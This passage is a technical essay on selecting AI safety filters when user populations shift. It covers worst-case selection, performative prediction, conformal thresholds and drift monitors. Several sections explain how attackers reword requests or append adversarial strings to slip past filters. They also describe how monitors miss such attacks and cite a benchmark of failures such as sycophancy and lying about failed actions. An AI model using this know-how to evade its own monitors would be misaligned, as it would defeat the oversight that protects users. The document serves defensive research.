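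Most of the work would be finding the margins. With 10,000 requests and 100 rewordings of each, 20 filters would have to produce 20 million scores in total. That is feasible for small classifiers but would take far more compute for filters that reason about each request. Every filter should score the same rewordings, and someone would have to check that reworded harmful requests were still harmful. A search tailored to each filter, like the one Le and colleagues use for images, would find more mistakes, but each filter would have to get the same search effort.

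The number of populations matters more than the number of requests in each. With 200 harmful requests in a population, the standard error of a 10% miss rate is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough. But a population can't help compare the rules if they all choose the same filter for it. If two rules chose different filters for all 20 populations, one rule would have to do better on at least 15 before chance became an unlikely explanation. If they differed on only eight, one would have to do better on all eight. These thresholds are somewhat too low, because the 20 comparisons reuse most of the same data. The researchers should therefore check how often the rules disagree before running the full test.

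Tests should also include random splits, where the user population doesn't change. Average-case selection should do at least as well there, and the difference would show how much performance worst-case selection loses when there is no shift.

To be worth using, the Wasserstein rule would have to beat both worst-group selection and selection by average performance. If it only matched worst-group selection, a company could skip the search for margins and spend the money on labelling groups of users instead.

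## Does the guarantee hold when users adapt to the filter?

A test with 20 fixed populations assumes that people would send the same requests whichever filter the company chose. That is reasonable for changes such as a university signing up or cheap attack tools appearing, which affect traffic in much the same way under any filter. But the filter itself causes other changes. People whose requests it blocks may rephrase them, give up or move to another company's model, and attackers look for requests that it lets through.

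These reactions can make a filter look better than it is. In the earlier chemistry example, the filter blocked experts' questions most often, and its over-refusal rate was about 2.7% when experts sent 5% of the questions. If half of the experts leave in frustration, the rate falls to about 2.1% even though the filter hasn't improved.

How much people react may depend on whether they know about the filter. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, a filter hid offensive posts from half of the users, who then saw 95% fewer of them. Over the next 60 days, these users visited, read and posted about as much as the other half, and wrote no fewer offensive posts.

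But these trials varied what people saw, not whether their own posts were hidden, so they are weak evidence about people blocked by a filter. Grüning and Katsaros also describe a more relevant earlier study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to post similar ones. Hiding comments without notice had no significant effect. AI users usually know when a model has refused, so they are more like the commenters who were notified. Some may be deterred, but others learn that they need to change their request.

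### A different population for each filter

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the population they make predictions about. Let P(f) be the population that sends requests when filter f is in use, and L(f, Q) the expected loss of f on a population Q. With a fixed ambiguity set, the company chooses the filter with the lowest value of

highest L(f, Q) over all Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ε

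The reference population P and the radius ε are the same for every candidate. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let both depend on the model. For filters, the quantity to minimise becomes

highest L(f, Q) over all Q with W(P(f), Q) ≤ ε(f)

If the radius is zero, this is simply L(f, P(f)), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk.

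A company can observe P(f) only after it deploys f, because its past traffic comes from people who were using the old filter. A shadow deployment doesn't solve this, because f doesn't refuse anyone during it and users have no reason to react.

Filters A and B from the first prevalence example show what can go wrong when users adapt. A misses fewer harmful requests than B but blocks more harmless ones, and the error rates and losses are unchanged. Suppose many attackers go elsewhere when A is in use, leaving three harmful requests in 10,000, but B attracts enough attackers to raise this to ten. The losses below are per 10,000 requests.

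| Filter in use | Harmful requests | Loss of A on this traffic | Loss of B on this traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 115 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 150 | 210 |

Whichever filter the company uses, the other one looks better on the latest traffic, so if it chose again every month, it would switch back and forth forever. It should instead compare the filters using the traffic each one gets when it is in use. That gives 115 for A and 210 for B, so the company should keep A.

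Using a fixed set of populations can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the company has been using A and allows for a prevalence of up to five in 10,000. The worst-case losses are then 125 for A and 110 for B, so it switches to B, expecting to lose at most 110. It loses 210 instead, because the set includes the population that A produces but not the one that B produces.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if no other model would do better on the population it produces. Neither A nor B is stable. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the population responds weakly and smoothly, meaning that

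W(P(f), P(g)) ≤ s × (distance between the parameters of f and g)

for a small enough s. Cutoffs can break this condition, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Their example is schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. A filter's threshold could cause a similar jump if a slight change let through one request that many attackers wanted to send.

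Farina and Perdomo prove that, however the population responds, a company can still reach stability by choosing at random among the models a learning algorithm has produced, provided the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data. A company with only A and B can't reach stability this way if attackers respond to whichever filter is currently in use, because for any mixture of the two, one of them alone would have had a lower loss on the same traffic.

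Stability is also the wrong goal if the company wants the lowest loss. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Filter A is the better choice here even though B would always have a lower loss on the traffic that arrives when A is deployed.

### Posts that stop at the boundary

To predict P(f), a company needs a theory of what its users want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides a simple one. The designer publishes a classifier, and each person can then change their input at a cost. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 units, so a rejected person switches to the lowest-cost accepted input if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise keeps their original input.

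Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply this idea to social media. Their users want to exaggerate what they would otherwise say to fit a harmful trend, such as election misinformation. A user who wanted to post x and instead posts z receives

(how far z goes in the direction of the trend, if the filter allows it) − c × (distance from x to z)²

where c is the user's cost of departing from what they meant to say. Without a filter, the post moves a distance of 1/(2c) towards the trend. With a filter, there are three cases:

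- If the exaggerated post is allowed, the user publishes it.
- If only the original is allowed, the user stops at the point on the boundary nearest to the exaggerated post.
- If even the original is blocked, the user either leaves it as it is or moves it to the boundary, whichever is worth more.

For example, a user at position 0 with c = 0.5 would move to position 1 without a filter. With a boundary at 0.6, the user stops there. Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion by the squared distance from the original post, so it falls from 1 to 0.36. They prove that adding a filter never increases the distortion of any user's post. But a boundary that restrains many users also blocks more content, and finding the best compromise is NP-hard (no known method is fast for every case), even for straight-line boundaries.

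They therefore tested an approximate method on synthetic data, with 500 posts in five clusters and users with different costs. As they raised the penalty for blocking content, more of it stayed up, while the reduction in distortion first grew and then shrank. The initial growth probably comes from the approximation, because they also prove that with exact solutions a higher penalty can never reduce distortion further. The experiments also don't show whether real people behave this way, since the simulated users were designed to follow the model's formula.

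Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a platform should draw its boundary where many posts are close to it, whereas worst-case selection tends to favour a boundary far from most requests. The recommendations differ because Ahmadi and colleagues' model has no true labels, and a post changed just enough to fall inside the boundary counts as a success. For an AI filter, a request changed in this way may be as harmful as the original.

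### A small average error can hide a certain failure

Attackers choose their requests, so a filter that rarely errs on the company's evaluation sample can still fail against them. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that, for any error rate above zero, a monitor can have an error no higher than that rate on a fixed distribution of conversations and still be defeated every time by some attacker. The attacker succeeds by deliberately causing mistakes that are rare in that distribution.

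The proof uses a monitor that calls everything safe and a distribution in which almost everything is safe. A company that measured the miss rate separately would see that this monitor misses every harmful conversation. But the same problem can occur among harmful requests alone. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests in a test will fail every time against someone who sends only the kind it misses.

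La Malfa and colleagues also prove that if a monitor's chance of missing any particular unsafe conversation is at most δ, and refusing everything is safe, then an attacker succeeds over N turns with probability at most Nδ. But if the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, δ is either zero or one, so missing even one unsafe conversation makes the bound useless.

Worst-case selection with a limited radius lies between these two standards. It accounts for attackers who search near the requests in the sample, but not for those who search farther away.

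Removing the limit can force a monitor to flag many harmless patterns. In another of their theorems, one of many possible patterns is harmful, and the developer has to learn which from a limited number of labelled examples. Suppose those examples could have covered at most a tenth of the patterns. A monitor with a 95% chance of flagging the harmful pattern, whichever it is, must then flag at least about three quarters of the harmless ones on average.

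### Why attackers don't share a budget

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 limits only the average change, so it treats attackers as if they shared a budget. If one makes a large change, the others can change less. Real attackers aren't limited in this way. With one ball around all requests, their budget would also depend on how many harmless users the company has. If harmless traffic doubled, each attacker could move about twice as far within the same radius. This is why, in the earlier example with rare harmful requests, a tiny radius was enough to get every attack through.

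A separate ball for harmful requests removes the dependence on harmless traffic, but the attackers still share a budget. Suppose each attacker is willing to rephrase a request by a distance of up to 0.5. Filter G misses 10% of past harmful requests, blocks another 10% with a margin of 0.1, and blocks the remaining 80% with a margin of 1. Filter H misses 2%, blocks 40% with a margin of 0.4, and blocks the remaining 58% with a margin of 1.

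| Miss rate | Filter G | Filter H |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests | 10% | 2% |
| Worst case, average move of up to 0.05 | 24% | 14.5% |
| After attackers rephrase | 20% | 42% |

The company would choose H whether it compared averages or worst cases within a radius of 0.05, but G does much better once attackers adapt. Their response moves the harmful population by 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 under G, which is within that radius, but by 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 under H, which is well outside it.

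A limit of 0.5 on how far each request can move, as in a ball of order infinity, would have given the right answers, 20% for G and 42% for H. In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, users change an input only if acceptance is worth the trouble to them, so the value of acceptance sets this limit.

Something must limit how much users change their requests to get past the filter, and it helps if changing a request makes it less useful to the sender. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing the harmful part of a message defeats its purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the assumptions about how hard messages are to change were partly wrong.

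A limit on each request works less well if a few attackers have far more time or motivation than the rest. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for this by analysing a set of shifts in which every case can move by up to ε and a share ρ of cases can change in any way. If a filter misses at least one possible request, its worst-case miss rate is then the share of harmful requests with a margin of at most ε, plus ρ, up to a maximum of 100%. If 5% of attackers are this determined, the figures become 25% for G and 47% for H. Adding ρ raises both rates equally, so it doesn't help the company choose between the filters, but it makes the guarantee more realistic.

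### A set wide enough for every response

The guarantee still holds when users adapt if a fixed set contains P(f) for every candidate filter f. The worst-case loss over that set is then an upper limit on the actual loss, whichever filter the company selects. Xue and Sun (2024) prove a similar result in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*. They start with a forecast of how the population will respond to each model and allow each forecast to be wrong by up to a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their guarantee therefore fails if users respond with requests that the forecast gave zero probability.

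For filters A and B, a wide enough set would include prevalences from three to ten in 10,000. The worst-case losses are then 150 for A and 210 for B, so the company correctly chooses A. But the guarantee is looser, since A's actual loss is only 115. A's worst case includes the attackers that B would have attracted, even though the company never uses B. If the company removed B from the list, it could shrink the set and guarantee a loss of at most 115. A company should therefore drop candidates that would provoke an extreme response before it calculates the worst case for the others.

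Filter-dependent sets avoid this problem because each candidate is tested only against the response it would cause, but they require a forecast for every filter. These forecasts are especially risky when users can't see the filter, as is usual with AI models. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that if people respond to a slightly wrong idea of a classifier, a designer who assumes people know the real one can make far more errors than expected. A limit on how much each request can change doesn't depend on what users believe. If nobody will rephrase by more than 0.5, a ball of that radius contains every rewording of the current requests, whichever filter is chosen. The ball doesn't cover people who arrive or leave because of the filter, so the company would still need a range for prevalence and for the mix of harmless users.

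The radius can also be derived from the smoothness condition of Perdomo and colleagues, although they don't propose this method. If past filter changes imply that s is about 0.1, and the candidate furthest from the current filter is at a distance of 2, a radius of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 around current traffic covers the response to every candidate. This assumes that users will react no more strongly to the next filter change than to previous ones, which is doubtful if attackers have since become more numerous or more skilled.

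## What else protects against a changed population?

Worst-case selection suits a company that can say how far its user population might shift but not in which direction. Often the company knows something more specific, such as which customers are about to arrive, or can wait to see how the population changes before committing to one filter. Several other methods use that knowledge or the chance to wait, and most of them need neither a ground cost nor a search for margins.

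### When the company knows the future mix

A company that knows what share of future requests each group will send can reweight its evaluation sample to match. Each request gets the weight

weight = the group's share of future requests / the group's share of the sample

and the company chooses the filter with the lowest weighted average loss.

In the earlier chemistry example, Anthropic's early classifiers did slightly better than the invented alternative when 5% of the questions were graduate-level. If a contract with a university will raise that share to 20%, each graduate-level question gets a weight of 4 and each general question a weight of about 0.84. The weighted rates are then 6.4% for the early classifiers and 4.0% for the alternative, so the company should choose the alternative. Worst-case selection over the two groups leads to the same choice, but it would do so even if the company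 expected fewer graduate-level questions, and the early classifiers would then be better.

The weighted average is a correct estimate of the future loss if the sample contains some requests from every group, and if the requests within each group, and the harm they do, stay the same. The estimate is less precise than an ordinary average. Its precision is roughly that of an unweighted sample of size

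(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 questions, 500 of them graduate-level, this comes to about 6,800. If the graduate-level share rose to 90%, it would be about 620.

If a company has unlabelled requests from its new users but no obvious way to group them, it can train a second classifier to tell old requests from new ones and use that classifier's odds as weights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Risk Control* that any classifier that outputs probabilities will work in principle.

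In practice the method can fail without warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried it on four safety classifiers, using each one's internal activations to compare old and new prompts. For three of the four, the second classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. With thousands of activations and only a few hundred prompts, a classifier can find some difference between almost any two sets.

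Compressing the activations to 32 numbers helped. Leong measured coverage, the share of cases in which the correct label was among the labels the method returned as plausible, with a target of 90%. On a set of real jailbreaks, compression raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. The test was harsh because all the old prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, and weights based on wording alone aren't meant to correct for a change in labels.

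### When the company will learn the prevalence later

A company that doesn't know how many of its requests will be harmful can still rule out most of its candidate filters. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) plots each classifier as a point, with its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of positive cases it catches on the vertical axis. For filters, these are the over-refusal rate and one minus the miss rate. A filter that blocks nothing is at (0, 0), and one that blocks everything is at (1, 1).

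They then draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Only filters on its upper-left edge can ever have the lowest expected loss. All points with the same loss lie on a line with slope

(1 − p) × R / (p × M)

where p is the prevalence, R the loss from an over-refusal and M the loss from a miss. The best filter is where the highest line with that slope touches the hull.

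In the first prevalence example, filter A misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while B misses 20% and blocks 0.1%. The company can discard a third filter that misses 14% and blocks 0.5%, because it is never the best choice, whatever the prevalence and losses. Neither A nor B is better than it on both errors, but it falls short of the line from B to A. To reach that line, a filter that blocks 0.5% of harmless requests can miss at most 13.3% of harmful ones.

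The slopes of the hull's edges also show when to switch. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an over-refusal, the best choices are as follows.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 80,000 | Block nothing |
| From 1 in 80,000 to 6 in 10,000 | Filter B |
| From 6 in 10,000 to about 17% | Filter A |
| Above about 17% | Block everything |

Provost and Fawcett prove that if a system keeps all the classifiers on the hull and uses the right one for the current conditions, no available classifier has a lower expected cost, whatever the prevalence and the pair of costs. Worst-case selection offers a weaker guarantee. If prevalence could be anywhere from three to ten in 10,000, it would choose A and keep it, while a company that kept both filters could use B in months when prevalence is low.

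The system still needs an estimate of prevalence once it is in use, but a rough one is often enough. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a missed case between $200 and $250, and the same classifier is best across both ranges. The proof also assumes that each classifier's two error rates are fixed. If attackers reword their requests or experts replace beginners, those rates can change, and a filter that the company discarded may belong on the new hull.

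### When the worst case is too cautious

Worst-case selection gives the most weight to the population with the highest losses, even if no filter could do much better there. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose minimising the largest regret instead. A filter's regret on a population is its loss minus the loss of the best candidate for that population.

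The two rules can lead to different choices between filters A and B. Suppose either three or eight requests in 10,000 will be harmful. The losses below are per 10,000 requests.

| Harmful requests | Loss of A | Loss of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115 | 70 | 45 | 0 |
| 8 | 140 | 170 | 0 | 30 |

A has the lower worst-case loss (140 against 170), but B has the lower worst-case regret (30 against 45). With A, the company would do well if attacks rose but would refuse far too many people if attacks didn't rise. B still has the lower worst-case regret if prevalence can take any value between three and eight, because the largest regret is always at one end of that range.

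Agarwal and Zhang's example shows why noise matters. The task is to guess an average, the loss is the squared error, and the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6. In one population every value is 0.1, and in the other the values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both guesses do worst on the second population, and the worst-case rule chooses 0.6 because its loss there is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.25 of that loss is unavoidable, and on the first population 0.6 has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.04 for 0.3. Regret is the extra loss compared with the better candidate for each population, and its largest value is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3. A filter faces unavoidable loss of this kind when attackers and defenders send identical text, so regret may be the better guide for a company whose products differ in how often that happens.

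Regret has an odd weakness, which another of their examples brings out. The numbers here are theirs, with a small quantity set to 0.01.

| Candidate | Loss on population 1 | Loss on population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The worst-case rule picks the third candidate, which seems right. The regret rule picks the second, because its largest regret is 0.50 and the third's is 0.51. If the company deleted the first candidate, which neither rule would select, the regret rule would switch to the third. A company that uses regret should therefore first remove candidates it would never deploy.

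Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with n training examples, the largest regret of the model their method learns exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount proportional to B/√n, where B here is the largest weight that any population gives to an example. Their populations are all reweightings of the original one, so the guarantee doesn't cover entirely new kinds of request. Choosing by largest regret can also still lead to extreme caution. If prevalence could take any value, this criterion would rank refusing everything above filters C and D from the discussion of separate balls.

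### When the company can name an acceptable miss rate

Conformal risk control sets a filter's threshold so that its expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit α. The company scores n requests that it knows to be harmful and picks the highest threshold for which

(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is a precaution that counts the next harmful request as a miss. With 1,000 harmful requests and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through up to 49. With fewer than 19 harmful requests, even a threshold that misses none fails the test, and the company has to block everything.

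Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the next harmful request then gets through with probability at most α if it comes from the same population as the sample. They assume nothing about the shape of that population or the quality of the filter, but they do assume that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. This is true of misses but not of a total that also counts over-refusals, so the method can't limit the expected loss L directly.

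The probability in this guarantee is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses more. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use a stricter version that holds with 90% confidence for the sample actually drawn. Their filters are general language models prompted to do the job, which often give only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. They vary the prompt instead and calculate an upper confidence limit on each prompt's miss rate. They then consider only the prompts whose limit is at most α and choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs.

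Every prompt that passed this test also met its target on fresh data, but the prompts blocked many harmless documents. On a set of documents with hidden malicious instructions, one prompt chosen to miss at most 10% of attacks missed 1% and blocked 22% of harmless documents. With the limit raised to 30%, the chosen prompt missed 18% of attacks and blocked 11% of harmless documents. Jawad and colleagues wrote 20 prompts in advance, but none could be certified in four of twelve settings. A second procedure, which rewrites prompts in response to their mistakes, produced a certified prompt in all twelve. The researchers warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate the certificate.

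The right correction depends on how requests change. If a share d of harmful requests changes arbitrarily, the miss rate can rise by at most d, so a company could aim for α − d instead of α. If every request changes a little, the company can lower the filter's threshold. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that shifting the threshold by η preserves the guarantee when no score moves by more than η. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* combines the two corrections. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests could change in any way, and that the scores of the rest could fall by up to 0.1. To keep misses below 5%, the company would set the threshold for a 3% miss rate and then lower it by 0.1.

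These corrections are also worst cases, but over a ball of scores instead of a ball of requests. They take little computation, but the company has to predict how far scores will fall, which differs from filter to filter. Long and colleagues also compare the two approaches as protection against sampling error alone. The conformal correction works for any distribution of scores, while a Wasserstein radius with the same guarantee depends on properties of the distribution that the company doesn't know. So it would make sense to use the conformal method for sampling error and keep a radius for changes in users.

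Without a correction, thresholds set on one dataset often fail on another. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which covers tasks such as extracting data from text, fixed thresholds missed their target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. Too large a correction is also wasteful. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) combined reweighting with training that brings the old and new populations closer together. Their lists of plausible answers were on average 37% smaller than a worst-case method's, but coverage could still fall about 3 percentage points short of its target.

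### Watching for a change

A company can also choose a filter for its present users and replace it when the user population changes. To do this, the company has to notice the change, usually without labels, because nobody can check every request as it arrives.

Leong tested a simple monitor that uses only the filter's scores. It compares the scores of the most recent 100 or 200 requests with stored scores from an initial set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of old and recent scores below the cut-off. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit set using traffic with no change.

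The test had 800 cells, covering four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed population, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or real jailbreaks. In 86.8% of cells, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It never missed a change, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 requests after the change.

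The delay varied widely between classifiers. Paraphrased prompts set off the alarm after about 28 requests for DeBERTa, a small classifier, and after 70 for Llama Guard. When the harmful prompts instead ended in strings of characters designed to fool DeBERTa, Llama Guard's alarm went off sooner than DeBERTa's.

Ordinary variety among harmless users can also trigger the monitor. When Leong added code, creative writing and other harmless material to DeBERTa's traffic, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using a representative mix lowered the rate to 2.6%.

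These delays are short because the traffic changed all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Real changes are usually partial, and the statistic cannot exceed the share of requests that changed. If harmful requests rise from one to ten in 10,000, the statistic moves by at most 0.0009, whereas one of Leong's alarm limits for a window of 100 was about 0.29. This kind of monitor would therefore not have detected the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 unless those attacks made up a large part of a product's traffic. In a simulation, methods that add up small deviations over time detected a change in 4% of requests after about 930 requests, but 4% is still far above the usual share of harmful requests.

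An alarm also shows only that scores have changed, not that the filter has become less accurate. A new group of harmless users can change the scores without causing any errors. An attack that makes harmful requests score like harmless ones leaves little for the monitor to detect. On 22 prompts altered to get past DeBERTa, DeBERTa's own monitor raised a valid alarm in only 2 of 40 runs. The monitor for Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, raised one in 14 of 40. Running a second filter purely for comparison may therefore be worthwhile.

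After an alarm, the company still has to label some recent requests before it can choose again. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, suggests measuring how much the population has changed and recalibrating only when the old threshold is close to exceeding its permitted error rate. Unlike worst-case selection, monitoring avoids the trade-offs of protecting against changes that never happen. But it doesn't protect against errors on requests that arrive before the company reacts, so it is better suited to errors that are tolerable for a few days than to errors such as helping someone build biological weapons.

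### Flagging what is unfamiliar

A company can check whether each conversation resembles the filter's training data, instead of monitoring the whole population. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, called MOOD, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing filters were trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one. The team therefore trained its own filters on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed actions.

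With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, a typical filter caught 91% of familiar failures but only 39% of unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues added a second score, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of harmless training conversations, relative to how much those activations normally vary. Flagging conversations by a weighted sum of the two scores raised the catch rate on unfamiliar failures to 45%. Jailbreaks showed the largest absolute gain, from 46% to 65%. For insecure code, the combination still caught less than 2%.

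The drawback is that the combination can also flag harmless conversations from new users, because those are unfamiliar too. When the team translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the original filter flagged none of them and the combination flagged 98.4%. A company that blocked everything flagged would have blocked nearly every harmless Swahili conversation when it launched in a Swahili-speaking country. After the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance score, the rate fell to 7.6%, with no loss in the average catch rate.

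That is an easy fix if the company knows which language the new users will write in. If it doesn't, it would do better to send unfamiliar requests to a reviewer or a slower filter than to refuse them. The method's main advantage over worst-case selection is that it needs neither a list of future populations nor a radius. However, it gives no guarantee about misses or over-refusals among new users.

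### Different rules for different users

All of these methods apply one policy to everyone at a time. A company can instead divide its users into groups and give each group its own policy, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

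Verification helps because it uses information that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose 1,000 people send the same security question and 20 of them are attackers. If a miss has a loss of 100 and an over-refusal has a loss of 1, a policy that treats everyone the same should refuse them all, for a total loss of 980. If 600 of the legitimate users and one attacker pass an identity check, the policy can answer those 601 people and refuse the rest, which reduces the total loss to 480.

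| Group | Legitimate users | Attackers | Loss if answered | Loss if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 980 | 20 | 2,000 | 980 |
| Verified | 600 | 1 | 100 | 600 |
| Unverified | 380 | 19 | 1,900 | 380 |

Answering the verified group and refusing the rest reduces the total loss to 480. If the company knows the losses in each group and verification adds no loss, choosing a separate policy for each group never has to result in a higher total loss than using a single policy, because the company could always give both groups the same one.

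Each policy also has to cover fewer possible populations, because a surge of anonymous attackers affects only the public policy and professional security teams can use the verified one. But the verified policy depends on how well the check keeps attackers out. In this example, answering stops being worthwhile once more than six attackers get into the verified group, which could happen if verified users resell their access.

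Users who can't qualify may end up worse off than under a single policy. Suppose eight of the 1,000 senders are attackers. A single policy should answer everyone, since answering loses 800 and refusing loses 992. If 600 legitimate users then move to the verified version, the unverified group consists of 392 legitimate users and the same eight attackers. Attackers make up 2% of this group, up from 0.8%, so the company should refuse the whole group. The total loss drops from 800 to 392, but all of it falls on legitimate users who previously got answers, such as students and independent researchers with no organisation to apply on their behalf.
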